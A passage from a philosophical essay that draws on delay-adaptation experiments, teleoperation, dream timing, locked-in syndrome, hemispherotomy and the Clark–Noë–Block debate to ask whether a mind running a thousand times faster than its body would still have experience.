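People adapt in this way only to short delays. With added delays of 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, the average shifts were 30, 13 and −4 milliseconds, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. Heron, Hanson and Whitaker (2009), in *Effect before Cause*, tested delays from 50 to 800 milliseconds with flashes, clicks and taps, and the visual effect again weakened as the delay grew. By the muscle-delay comparison, felt timing adapts at *k* = 3 and has more or less stopped adapting by *k* = 11. At *k* = 1,000, the muscle delay alone is, in mind time, fifty times the longest delay Stetson's team tried. People in the one-second condition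 still saw the flash, but their sense of when it came stayed the same.

People can also adapt to feedback that comes before their action. Rohde and Ernst (2013), in *To Lead and To Lag*, tracked the fingers of ten people closely enough to predict each button press and show a flash about 100 milliseconds before it. The point at which the press and flash felt simultaneous moved 24 milliseconds towards the early flash, and 22 milliseconds the other way when the flash came late. A mind that had adapted to a small speed-up could presumably adapt back.

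The feeling of having caused something also depends on timing. Arikan, Yarrow and Fiehler (2025), in *Recalibration of perceived agency transfers across modalities*, exposed 48 people to a 150-millisecond lag between a button press and a striped patch. They then asked either whether a press and a later stimulus were simultaneous or whether the press had caused the stimulus. The answers shifted by an average of 34 milliseconds across both questions and both types of stimulus, patches and tones. If this feeling adapts only over short delays, a mind that waits most of a minute for its finger to lift might see the finger move without feeling that it caused the movement.

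Skilled movement is a harder test than pressing a button, and the evidence on it is more mixed. Cunningham, Billock and Tsou (2001), in *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity*, used a computer game in which a square fell down the screen at a fixed speed and the player steered it between obstacles with a mouse. Because the square never slowed down, players couldn't cope with an added delay of 200 milliseconds by slowing down themselves. They learned to play with the delay, and crashed more often once it was removed. Some said that the square now seemed to move before their hand did.

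In *Doing and Time*, Kennedy (2009) repeated the experiment exactly but could not confirm the after-effect. Success rates fell by about 8 per cent after practice with the delay and by 1 per cent in a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Kennedy points out that crashes are a crude measure, since a player could be a tenth of a second off and still avoid every obstacle. In a second task, people turned their heads to steer a laser spot between two flashing lights, with a delay of 250 milliseconds. Afterwards they moved too early, a clear after-effect, but a separate test showed no change in when things seemed to happen.

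Predictability may account for some of the disagreement. In *Predictability is necessary for closed-loop visual feedback delay adaptation*, Rohde, van Dam and Ernst (2014) asked people to follow a moving dot with a cursor that lagged 200 milliseconds behind their hand. In some sessions, people could see the dot's path a second in advance. After about 17 minutes of practice with this preview, they moved too early when the delay was removed, and their perceived simultaneity had shifted by 31 milliseconds in one test and 38 in another. When they couldn't see the path ahead, they steadied the cursor by reacting more weakly to their errors, and fell further and further behind the dot. Dividing *b* by 1,000 in the model of the hand is the same remedy and has the same drawback.

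Two further results are discouraging for a fast mind that has to relearn its body. In *Dealing with delays does not transfer across sensorimotor tasks* (2014), de la Malla, López-Moliner and Brenner reported that learning to handle a delay in one task didn't help people in others, so the mind might have to retune each skill separately. Rohde and colleagues also describe 1966 work in which Richard Held and two co-workers found that delays interfere with adapting to prism spectacles. Kohler's subjects had recovered normal sight by exploring, and people appear to learn less from exploring when its results come late.

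### Moving, stopping and waiting

People can keep control even when a delay is far too long for their sense of timing to adapt. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) studied how people operate a mechanical hand remotely when the signal is delayed, as it would be between the Earth and the Moon. He reports that most operators worked out the same method without instruction. They moved the hand without waiting for feedback, stopped until they could see where it had ended up, and then made a correction. Others slowed all their movements until the delay no longer disrupted them.

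Moving and waiting works because nobody corrects an error on the basis of an out-of-date picture. It also makes the time a job takes easy to predict. If the job takes *T*₀ seconds without a delay and needs *N* pauses, the total is roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the delay in seconds and *r* is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a five-second job with four pauses takes nearly 19 seconds. Three later operators used the method with a more complicated arm and a delay of 3.5 seconds, which corresponds to *k* = 71 by the muscle-delay comparison. They managed the tasks, though the delay cost them most time in the final, precise positioning.

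The habit of moving and then pausing is difficult to suppress. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study motivated by remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose a pace and a time limit to prevent it.

An accelerated mind could use the same method at any speed. With a muscle delay of 0.05 seconds and almost no reaction time, the five-second job would take about 5.2 seconds of clock time, so the body would look quick and sure to an onlooker. But at *k* = 1,000, the job would take nearly an hour and a half of mind time. The mind would also alternate between acting and checking instead of adjusting continuously, which matters most for a theory that identifies experience with moment-by-moment interaction.

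### Catching a ball without gravity

Some of our expectations about timing concern the world rather than our own movements. In *Does the brain model Newton's laws?*, McIntyre, Zago, Berthoz and colleagues (2001) had astronauts on the space shuttle Columbia catch a ball launched towards them from above. On Earth the ball speeds up as it falls, but in orbit it keeps a constant speed and so arrives later. According to *NeuroWatch* (2001), a journal's summary of the work, this is a useful test because our eyes judge speed well and acceleration badly, so catchers on the ground must get their timing partly from an expectation about gravity.

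The astronauts kept that expectation in orbit and reacted too early. According to a Paris Descartes research centre, people adjust only after several days in space. Senot, Zago and colleagues describe a related bias in *When up is down in 0g*. People start to move slightly earlier for a ball coming from above than for one coming from below, however the ball moves.

An accelerated mind would face a different mismatch. In mind time, every speed is divided by *k*, but gravity is an acceleration, so it is divided by *k*². At human speed, a ball thrown horizontally at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres in the first second and drops 4.9 metres. At *k* = 10, it travels 50 centimetres in the first second of mind time and drops only about 5 centimetres. The whole path has the same shape, but the part the mind sees in any one of its seconds looks nearly straight. A mind copied from a human brain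 would presumably expect the ball to drop much sooner than it did. Unlike the astronauts, it would have plenty of time to notice the mistake before the ball arrived, but it might need many throws to stop making it.

The astronauts could see the ball clearly even when they mistimed the catch. None of these experiments suggests that experience ends when people can no longer adapt, but they were poorly suited to detecting that. When a flash or a robot hand lagged, the subjects' eyes, heads and limbs still responded at their usual speed, whereas at *k* = 1,000 all of them would lag together. Dreams and paralysis interrupt far more of the loop, so they test more directly whether experience needs it.

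## Can experience continue when the loop is cut?

Dreamers see places and walk about in them while lying almost still with their eyes shut. In *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature*, Revonsuo (2002) raised this as an objection to O'Regan and Noë. He argued that their theory can't plausibly explain why the brain regularly produces vivid visual experience during REM sleep, when the eyes dart about under closed lids and the brain blocks most commands to the muscles. Almost all dreams have the form of "being-in-the-world", with the dreamer in the middle of a scene. If experience this rich can continue without a live sensorimotor loop, an accelerated mind may not need a world at all.

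The equations make dreaming an unusually simple case. Suppose that a sleeper's sensory input stays roughly constant, at *s*₀. In mind time, the mind's equation becomes

*dm/dτ* = *F*(*m*, *s*₀).

Neither *k* nor the world appears in it. An accelerated dreamer would go through the same states as a human-speed dreamer who started from the same state, but *k* times faster. In waking life, only a world sped up by the same factor guarantees this. In a dream, the world speeds up with the dreamer because the same brain produces both the street and the experience of walking down it.

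### How long a walk takes in a dream

All this assumes that dreams unfold over time while people sleep. The nineteenth-century French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended under the guillotine, and woke to find that a piece of his bed had fallen on his neck. He concluded that the whole dream had arisen at the moment of waking. In the 1950s, William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman tested the idea by waking people after either 5 or 15 minutes of REM sleep and asking them which it had been. People were right 92 times out of 111.

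Lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, allow a more direct measurement. In *Time for actions in lucid dreams* (2014), Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues asked them to do set tasks in their dreams and to mark the beginning and end of each by looking left, right, left, right. The sleeper's real eyes make the same movements, and electrodes record them.

| Task | People | Time awake | Time in a lucid dream | Difference |
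|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 10, then 20, then 30 | 5 | 50.3 s | 64.0 s | 27% longer |
| Walking 10, then 20, then 30 steps | 7 | 37.7 s | 57.5 s | 53% longer |
| A short gymnastic routine | 8 | 6.6 s | 8.1 s | 23% longer |

The difference for counting could be due to chance, and two earlier studies had found hardly any difference. One of those studies also found that squats took about 40 per cent longer in dreams. The groups were very small, and the team discarded 16 of its 37 recorded dreams, most often because an eye signal was missing. One discarded dreamer had done the gymnastics in slow motion, taking 14.8 seconds instead of 5.6, and reported a forward roll that "lasted almost eternally". But relative durations were similar in dreams and waking life. Thirty steps took nearly three times as long as ten in both.

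Erlacher and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra time. The dreaming brain gets no feedback from the muscles and may respond by programming more effort into each movement, or it may work more slowly in REM sleep. When rats replayed a learned task in their sleep, activity in one part of their brains ran about 1.4 times slower on average than when they were awake. On either explanation, the brain sets the pace of a dreamed walk, with no ground or gravity limiting it. For a mind at *k* = 1,000, those 60 steps would take about ten and a half hours of mind time with a real body, but less than a minute in a dream.

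Lucid dreams are imperfect evidence about a severed loop. According to *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, a dreamer who signals to the laboratory is almost always partly aroused and has regained some waking control over movement. So the dreams researchers can time best are probably not the most cut off from the body. Ordinary dreams are more isolated, but we know them only from what people remember.

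### Awake but unable to act

People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, can't speak or move their limbs. They are clearly conscious. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and some have dictated whole letters that way. Some surgical patients who receive a paralysing drug with too little anaesthetic are also conscious during the operation and describe it later. These cases are strong evidence against any theory in which every experience requires a bodily movement. But the paralysis removes only the outgoing half of the loop, since the patients still hear voices and feel pain.

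Direct stimulation of the brain bypasses the senses. When surgeons apply a small current to the visual cortex of an awake patient, the patient often reports flashes of light, although there is no light and no eye movement to explore it. Sá Pereira, de Souza Filho and Barcellos (2023), in *Brain Patterns Shaping Embodied Activities of Their Bodily Limbs*, emphasize a more elaborate experiment from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis. Electrodes recorded activity in one rat's cortex as it chose between two options, and samples of that activity were passed into the cortex of a second rat, which learned to make the same choice. Sá Pereira and colleagues conclude that perceiving is an activity of the brain. That conclusion seems premature, because the second rat was moving about and earning rewards throughout, so its own loop was intact, and its choices don't reveal what it experienced.

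Their example of phantom limbs is better. Many people who lose a leg go on feeling pain in the missing foot, though there is no foot to take part in any loop. Yet the loop still matters, because the pain can change when a mirror supplies a visual substitute for it. In a small trial that Sá Pereira and colleagues describe, patients tried to move both feet while watching a mirror image of the remaining one. Within four weeks, their average pain fell from about 30 to about 5 on a 100-point scale. Pain got worse for three of the six patients who did the same with the mirror covered, and for four of the six who only imagined the movement.

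It is harder to take away sensation for long without touching the brain. People who spend hours in a dark, silent room keep thinking, and some begin to see or hear things. Barandiaran says in passing that long-term sensorimotor deprivation amounts to "mental death". One of the two works he cites uses the phrase to describe the core of a severe form of post-traumatic stress disorder. People with that disorder suffer, and suffering is an experience, so "mental death" in this sense doesn't end experience, though it may do a person terrible damage.

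### A hemisphere with nothing attached

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, produces the most complete isolation of brain tissue that surgeons bring about in a living person. They disconnect a diseased half of the cortex from the other half and from the structures beneath it, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected half can't send commands and receives no sensory signals, except smell in some cases. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody can detect from outside.

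All three then helped to make the first recordings of it in people who were awake. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, placed electrodes on the scalps of ten children before surgery and again between about seven months and three years afterwards. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three those of a large part of one. The main measure was how the strength *P* of the brain's electrical activity falls off with frequency *f*. If

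*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*^β,

then β is the slope of a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a more negative β means that slow waves dominate. In all ten children β was more negative after the operation on the isolated side. It fell between the values that healthy children show in moderately deep and very deep sleep. The connected side stayed in the range for wakefulness. The team provisionally infers that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

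Sleep-like waves don't prove that the isolated cortex is unconscious. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the study, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. The isolated cortex was also diseased, and its activity was already somewhat slow before the operation.

Brain scans are more encouraging. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI to examine eight isolated hemispheres for the default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes more active when people remember or daydream. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people, though the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker. Bauer's team treats the network as necessary for consciousness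 but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in coma, which makes the scans weak evidence of awareness. Both groups suggest probing the tissue directly and measuring how complex its response is.

The cause of the slow waves matters most for an accelerated mind. The connected hemisphere had also been cut off from the other one, but its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo's team therefore thinks the main cause is the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex awake. A dreamer has lost most contact with the world but keeps those signals, and dreams vividly. A whole-brain emulation would presumably include the thalamus and brainstem, running as fast as the rest. So even if an isolated hemisphere has no experience, that is little reason to think a complete but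 solitary mind would have none.

### What enactivists make of dreams

Noë's best-known answer is that dreams aren't the same kind of experience as perception, because they lack its detail and stability without a world to stabilize them. Many dreams do lack these qualities, but perhaps not enough of them to support his answer. *Dreaming of a stable world* argues that the dreamed scene, like the waking one, mostly seems to stay put while the dreamer looks around it. Where dreams are unstable, the cause could be the unusual state of the sleeping brain rather than the absence of a world. More importantly, unstable dreams are still experiences, so Noë's answer could at best defend a claim about perception, not about experience in general.

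A more careful version of the argument says that seeing a real cup and dreaming of one might be different experiences even if the cups looked exactly alike. The back of a real cup is already there to be explored, whereas a dreamed cup has no back until you turn it round and your brain makes one up. On this view, an accelerated mind in an unmatched world is better off than a dreamer, because the cup it sees has a back to explore, however long the cup takes to turn.

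In *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being* (2016), Thompson describes the self as something we enact in being aware, which changes with the way we are aware. When we work with our hands, we enact a bodily self geared to our surroundings, and this self recedes when a mental task absorbs us. On this account, dreaming can be another activity of the living body. *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies* disputes the view that dreaming is a natural form of "cranial envatment", in which the brain might as well be in a vat. Windt (2018), in *Predictive brains, dreaming selves, sleeping bodies*, links dream imagery to muscle activity and the sense of balance during sleep, and Barkasi, in *Does what we dream feel present?*, discusses dreams that arise from muscle twitches.

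If they are right, the sleeper's input isn't really constant, and the equation above is only an approximation. At *k* = 1,000, an accelerated brain asleep in an ordinary body would receive a heartbeat about once every 17 minutes of mind time. Its dreams might well be different, but there is less reason to expect them to stop, because nobody has shown that dreams need these signals, only that dreams absorb them. An emulation with no living body would fail Thompson's requirement at any speed.

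Some enactivists go further and hold that perceiving, imagining and dreaming are inseparable. *Dreaming*, a commentary on that proposal, finds that a strict reading of it lacks evidence.

The remaining answer, which Noë has also suggested, is that perhaps a dream can reproduce perception, but only because the dreamer has spent years awake, moving and sensing. This is difficult to refute, since everyone who reports a dream has such a history, and the isolated hemispheres had one too. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the loop has to be running now. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, makes the same point about people who learn to see through camera-driven vibrations on their backs. Their training shows that moving the camera tunes the brain, but not that the tuned brain still needs the movement.

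Clark's *Dreaming the Whole Cat* (2012) explains how experience might continue when the loop is cut. It describes perception as relying on a generative model, with which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. A brain that can predict what a cat looks like can also produce an image of one without any input. An emulation of an adult brain would inherit this model, along with everything else its original had learned from the world.

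### Doing something or knowing how to do it

These disputes often depend on an ambiguity in the theories. Noë writes that what we perceive depends on "what we do (or what we know how to do)". Someone who is asleep or has locked-in syndrome does almost nothing but still knows how to do a great deal, so whether the theory allows for their experience depends on whether know-how is enough without action.

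Noë sometimes clearly makes experience depend on present coupling with the world. In *Out of Our Heads*, Noë (2009) compares consciousness to money, which gets its value from the practices around it, not from the paper it is printed on. He suggests that his consciousness now may depend on his brain, his history and his current interaction with the wider world. Elsewhere he seems to treat sensorimotor skill as enough. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, objects that O'Regan and Noë present their account as based on skill but rely on assumptions from the older view that cognition rests on knowing facts.

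A person can keep a skill after losing the ability to use it. Sá Pereira and colleagues describe the Brazilian pianist João Carlos Martins, who lost the use of both hands after injuries and operations that severed nerve connections to them. They say he surely still knew how to play Bach, and they offer this as a refutation of enactivism. But the case is a problem only for theories that require the skill to be in use, not for those that require only the know-how.

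Noë's account of "virtual presence" tries to combine the two. We seem to see a scene in colour and detail out to its edges, although our eyes pick up fine detail only in a small central region. According to Noë, the rest is present "as accessible", because we can move our eyes to see it when we need to, much as a computer can fetch a page from a distant server when we want to read it.

Clark accepts that we could fetch the detail, but replies that the argument was about the experience we are having, not those we could have. Noë responds that every part of experience involves such potential, so experience is "virtual all the way in". Even when you look straight at one patch of a colourful shirt, the patch has parts you haven't yet attended to. Clark finds this obscure. It could mean that we can always attend to more, which doesn't show where experience happens, or that experience takes time,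 which is also true of processes inside the brain. I think Clark is right that the argument doesn't show that experience extends beyond the head, though Noë may still be right about what seeing is like.

Speed adds a difficulty that neither of them discusses. At *k* = 1,000, a glance takes five minutes of mind time. Detail that arrives so slowly is still accessible in some sense, but not as soon as the mind needs it. If presence depends on quick access, the edges of the scene might stop feeling present to an accelerated mind, even with its eyes open. They should feel as present as ever if presence depends on knowing how to look.

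Barandiaran is sympathetic to enactivism but thinks virtual presence has to be located inside the brain, because the live sensorimotor loop never covers everything we perceive in a thing. He proposes that the brain contains virtual sensorimotor loops, in which areas that prepare movements exchange signals with areas that receive sensation, without any movement. He suspects Noë wouldn't accept this. The proposal leaves open how the brain combines virtual loops with real ones, which Barandiaran regards as the next problem for enactivists.

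His proposal fits an accelerated mind fairly well. By Barandiaran's figures, a visual percept takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to form, enough time for signals to cross the brain and return three to five times. Because these exchanges are internal, they would speed up with the rest of the mind. At *k* = 1,000, the percept would form in 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, still with three to five exchanges, but a loop through a real arm would lag as much as before.

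### Eleven months alone

Suppose a mind at *k* = 1,000 loses its connection to the outside overnight. Eight hours of clock time is 11 months of mind time. If experience of every kind requires present coupling to the world, the mind has no experience until morning, but dreams make that very hard to believe. If only perception requires it, the mind stops perceiving but still has memories, thoughts, imagination and dreams. If practical knowledge is enough, the mind may go on having experiences as rich as the most vivid dreams.

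Dreams are better evidence for this over short periods of isolation than over long ones. A period of REM sleep rarely lasts much more than an hour, and a day of ordinary contact with the world follows. At *k* = 1,000, an hour of mind time takes 3.6 seconds of clock time. Dreams are therefore good evidence that a fast mind could manage a few seconds of clock time by itself, but little evidence that it could manage a whole night. Locked-in patients can remain conscious for years, but their senses still work.

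The know-how itself might fade in 11 months without use. Imagined practice could slow this. Erlacher and colleagues note that mental rehearsal improves athletes' performance, and that practising a movement in lucid dreams can improve it in waking life. But a mind rehearsing alone can check its practice only against its own expectations. If its sense of how far a cup moves when pushed became inaccurate, the imagined cup would move the wrong distance, and the mind would probably not find out until it next pushed a real one.

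## Is the loop part of experience or only its cause?

Dreams show that some experience can do without a live loop, but the loop might still be part of waking perception. Clark points out that many of our experiences make no use of the auditory cortex, and that we can't infer from this that it never contributes to any. Whether the loop is part of seeing and touching depends on where the causes of an experience end and the experience itself begins. Clark draws that line at the brain mainly on the grounds that the body is too slow to be part of the experience. The body would be even slower relative to an accelerated mind.

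### Causes and constituents

Block objects that Noë mistakes a cause of experience for a constituent of it. The objection depends on Block's exact definition of a constituent, which Thompson and Cosmelli quote. In effect, we take any set of conditions that guarantees a certain experience and remove everything we can without losing the guarantee. What remains is what the experience consists of, or its "minimal supervenience base". Noë thinks the skilled, active body would remain, while Block thinks nothing outside the brain would.

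Block also divides the brain's contribution into a core and enabling conditions. The core is the activity that makes the difference between, for example, seeing red and seeing green. The enabling conditions, such as activity in the thalamus and brainstem, make it possible for the person to experience anything at all.

Block argues that experience doesn't require a body. He imagines a brain that forms by chance out of drifting particles, in exactly the state that accompanies one of your experiences, and he thinks the experience would occur. Thompson and Cosmelli see no reason to think so. They compare such a brain to a stomach outside a body, which might go through all the states of a stomach after lunch without digesting anything. They also think Block misreads Noë by treating enactivism as a theory about which physical parts produce an experience. They begin instead with what perceiving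 is. If perceiving is a way of interacting with the world, its machinery has to include whatever does the interacting.

The stomach comparison works only if experience resembles digestion. Digestion happens to food, so a stomach can't digest without any. Pain in a phantom foot doesn't require a foot, which suggests that at least some experience is different. But Block's chance brain rests on an intuition too, and Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, argues that neither view deserves to be the default. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Susan Hurley, observes that nobody understands how any physical process gives rise to experience, so nobody is in a good position to insist that only processes inside the head could do it.

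### An orchestra and its conductor

Clark draws on the work of Hurley, Noë, Thompson and Cosmelli to construct what he takes to be the enactivists' best argument. He calls it DEUTS, for "dynamic entanglement plus unique temporal signature". Entanglement means that brain, body and surroundings influence one another so densely that a change in one can't be separated from the state of the whole. Our sense of balance, for example, depends partly on blood pressure and the weight of the abdominal organs. The temporal signature is the specific sequence of states a brain must go through for a given experience to occur.

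Noë argues that experience depends on the world by comparing experience to a dance, which can't happen in an instant. An exact copy of your brain that existed only for an instant would therefore have no experience, and if it lasted longer, any experience it had would be due to its interaction with its surroundings. Clark accepts that experience may take time. But an accident that could copy a brain for an instant could presumably copy it for ten seconds, and the copy would then go through the whole sequence without help from its surroundings.

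Hurley answers that some sequences may be impossible in nature without a body and a world to support them. Clark compares this to a large orchestra that can play in a certain way only under its conductor. Noë suggests that the taste of wine may be an example, if rolling the liquid across the tongue is the only way to produce exactly that experience.

In *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, Facchin and Negro (2020) simplify a thought experiment that Hurley used to support the claim. Two identical people stand in identical white rooms, each with a black ball on the right. One person's ball is then moved to the left, and that person is given lenses that swap left and right. As long as both stand still, their eyes receive the same pattern of light and their brains can stay in the same state. But when both reach out with their right hands, one touches the ball and the other touches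 nothing, so their brain states diverge. To keep their brains alike while they act, you would have to make their rooms alike again.

The thought experiment makes a good case that an active brain can't easily run independently of its surroundings. It doesn't show that the room is part of the experience, because once the brains have diverged, Block can explain the difference in experience by the difference between the brains. Clark similarly points out that a television picture depends on the incoming signal at every moment, but that this doesn't make the transmitter part of the local machinery that produces the picture. Yet he admits that this leaves a stalemate, since neither enactivists nor their opponents can show whether the world is more than a transmitter.

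### How slow is the body?

To break the stalemate, Clark takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that consciousness may need access to information at a much higher rate than our connection to the environment allows. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith offered a physical reason for the difference. Bodies have mass, so they respond slowly to the brain and act as a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones.

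A simple filter of this kind passes a share of each signal equal to

1/√(1 + (*f*/*f*₀)²),

where *f* is the signal's frequency and *f*₀ is the filter's cut-off. As an illustration, take an arm with a cut-off of 5 cycles per second. If the brain tells it to wave once a second, it makes 98 per cent of the movement. At 5 waves a second it makes 71 per cent, at 40 it makes 12 per cent, and at 1,000 it makes half of one per cent. A real arm would probably lose the fast signals even more steeply.

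Clark then supposes that conscious experience requires separate groups of neurons to fire together with millisecond precision, perhaps to bind pieces of information into a single percept. A signal that marks events to the millisecond usually has components of hundreds of cycles a second, and the arm would remove nearly all of them. The arm could therefore influence the process but not take part in it. Clark accepts that slow gestures can be part of how we reason, and that some experiences may occur only when the world drives the brain in a distinctive way. Wine may have to roll across the tongue to taste as it does, but on his account the tongue and the wine would still be causes of the taste and not parts of it.

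All this depends on whether consciousness needs such precise timing. Clark cites evidence that neurons far apart in the cortex can synchronise to the millisecond, but this does not show that experience requires it. He mentions the alternative that synchrony accompanies attention, which then lets information into working memory. A slow process can also carry precise timing. A pendulum may take a second to swing, but a good instrument can detect when it passes the middle to within a millisecond. A slow body therefore makes millisecond coordination harder, especially if the signals are noisy, but not impossible.

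### Fast eyes, slow moods and a device behind the ear

Thompson and Cosmelli object that the eye isn't slow in the way Clark's argument requires. Light passes through the moving eye and reaches the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time the brain then takes to build up coordinated activity. They are right about the incoming half of the loop, and Clark went too far in extending Eliasmith's point to it. But Eliasmith was describing the outgoing half, from brain to world, and a signal can't get round the loop faster than its slowest stage allows.

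They also accuse Clark of assuming what he has to prove. Looking for a fast internal process that produces an experience makes sense if the experience is an internal state. But if perceiving is an interaction, fast brain processes are a necessary part of it, and Clark's argument doesn't show that they are enough. This objection is fair, but it returns the debate to the stalemate Clark was trying to escape.

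Their objection about the background state of being conscious at all seems stronger. What we see may change several times a second, but being awake lasts all day and changes slowly, so a slow body could still contribute to it. Being awake also depends on parts of the brain that help regulate the body and constantly exchange signals with it. Even if Clark has found the processes that settle the details of a percept, he hasn't addressed what the body contributes to being conscious at all.

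Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, grants that one kind of experience depends on fast processing in the nervous system, and that in rational humans this kind brings with it the capacity for reflection. But he asks how Clark can rule out a second, unreflective kind that occurs at slower rates throughout the living body. In Hanna's own view, experience extends to the heart, the glands and the immune system, but not beyond the skin.

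Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, doubts that speed matters in principle. The parts of a mechanical watch move at different rates, and the watch works as long as each part does its job at the right time. Vold adds that a lot of fast processing is unconscious. A skilled driver steers and brakes without attending to it, and the processes responsible must keep up with the road. This is a particular problem for Clark and Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can hold some of the beliefs of a man with Alzheimer's disease. They need a reason why unconscious states can extend into the world and conscious ones can't. Clark's reason is that a stored belief can wait until someone needs it, whereas experience has to be put together moment by moment. This distinguishes experience from the beliefs in the notebook, but it doesn't distinguish experience from the driver's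 reflexes, which are unconscious and can't wait either.

Even if speed matters, future technology might supply it. Vold imagines that doctors replace failing neurons with a device called an iCog, which sits on the ear like a hearing aid and connects to the brain by a wire through the ear canal. It could contain silicon chips, or living neurons joined to the rest by a long nerve fibre. If it did everything the lost neurons had done, it would be hard to deny it a part in the patient's experience just because it sat outside the skull. Clark largely concedes this. He limits his conclusion to standard humans "circa 2009" and says that fast links between brains and machines might change it. But an iCog is in effect a piece of brain in an unusual place, so it gives us little reason to think that an arm or a cup could be part of experience.

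A later exchange concerns predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, which underlies Clark's account of dreams. *Predictive processing and extended consciousness* explains that if the brain stores the sensorimotor rules as predictions, mastering them seems to be purely internal. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing*, use the same theory to argue that experience can extend into the body and the world. Their central reason, given in the blog post *5. Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness*, is that the brain's predictive model cannot be disconnected from the world, because only action tunes and maintains it.

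Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, have a reply to the familiar worry that this confuses training a brain with running it. They think of constitution as a process that unfolds over time. In a conversation, for example, each remark causes the next one and is also part of the conversation, so something can be both a cause and a constituent. But this example works because we already agree that both speakers are part of the conversation. It doesn't show whether the world is part of experience or only causes it.

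Facchin and Negro reply that the entanglement argument leads to "consciousness bloat", in which far too many things count as parts of experience. At a concert, the band drives a listener's brain through a distinctive sequence for two hours, but so does the power station that runs the amplifiers. In *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"* (2023), Kirchhoff and Kiverstein answer each challenge and conclude that none damages their case. They still need a way to include the band and exclude the power station, and they can't use speed to do it because the power station's influence is also fast.

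### The filter at a thousand times the speed

Clark and his critics were arguing about ordinary human minds, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. Suppose a mind runs at *k* = 1,000 but still has an ordinary arm. Neurons that fired within a thousandth of a second of each other now have to fire within a millionth. The arm's cut-off is still 5 cycles per second of clock time, or one cycle every 200 seconds of mind time. The table shows how much of a commanded movement the arm would make.

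| How often the command repeats, in mind time | Human speed | *k* = 1,000, unmatched world | *k* = 1,000, matched world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 17 minutes | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Once a second | 98% | 0.5% | 98% |
| 40 times a second | 12% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 1,000 times a second | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

The last two rows add little to Clark's case, because the arm was already too slow for millisecond processing. The second row matters more. At human speed, the arm follows a once-a-second command almost perfectly, so an enactivist could say that the body belongs to the slower parts of experience even if the fast parts are in the brain. In an unmatched world, the arm can't keep up with those slower parts either, only with changes that take the mind a quarter of an hour.

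Thompson and Cosmelli's point about the eye holds only in part for an accelerated brain. Light crosses the eyeball in about a ten-billionth of a second, which is fast enough for any mind considered here. But a biological retina takes a few hundredths of a second to respond, or tens of seconds of mind time at *k* = 1,000. The accelerated brain would form a percept in at most 0.2 milliseconds of clock time, so the eye would be hundreds of times slower than the brain instead of faster. If engineers sped up the retina too, the incoming half of the loop would keep up with the brain again, but the muscles that turn the eye would not.

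Their point about background consciousness also becomes harder to apply. An accelerated mind experiences a 16-hour waking day in less than a minute of clock time. A surge of adrenaline that takes ten minutes to subside in the body would last almost a week for the mind. The body could hardly regulate the mind's shifts of mood and alertness so slowly. Either the mind would have to regulate them internally, or the body would keep it in the same state for days.

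The second hand of Vold's watch goes round 720 times for each turn of the hour hand, yet both are parts of one mechanism. A ratio of about a thousand therefore doesn't by itself prevent two things from working together. But a watchmaker chose gears to suit that ratio, whereas a mind copied from a human brain expects the hand it controls to move within a fraction of a second. If the world isn't sped up to match the mind, the hand moves too late until the mind learns to expect the delay, and even then the hand can contribute only to very slow activities.

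Acceleration helps Clark's case, but less than the table suggests. The wider gap makes it more likely that whatever experience an accelerated mind has depends only on its own fast processing, but it doesn't show that such a mind has any experience. An enactivist can accept every number in the table and still conclude that a mind so much faster than its body has lost something that human perception includes.

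In a matched world, the arm's cut-off rises to 5,000 cycles per second of clock time and the percentages return to their human values. Every argument about speed is then exactly as strong for the accelerated mind as it is for us. This assumes that a virtual arm has virtual mass. If a designer gave the mind limbs that responded instantly, or connected its processing directly to the objects around it, Clark's reason for excluding those limbs or objects from experience would no longer apply.

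### A still room, a strange room or nothing

Speeding up a mind is equivalent to slowing down its world. So unless clock time itself matters to experience, we can work out what each side should say about the unmatched world by asking what an ordinary person would experience if the room, and their own arms and eyes, suddenly slowed down a thousandfold.

For Block and Clark, the answer depends on what the brain does when its input hardly changes. They should say that the person has ordinary experience of a nearly still scene, in a body that seems not to respond. This experience might include the fading that people report when a picture stays still on the retina.

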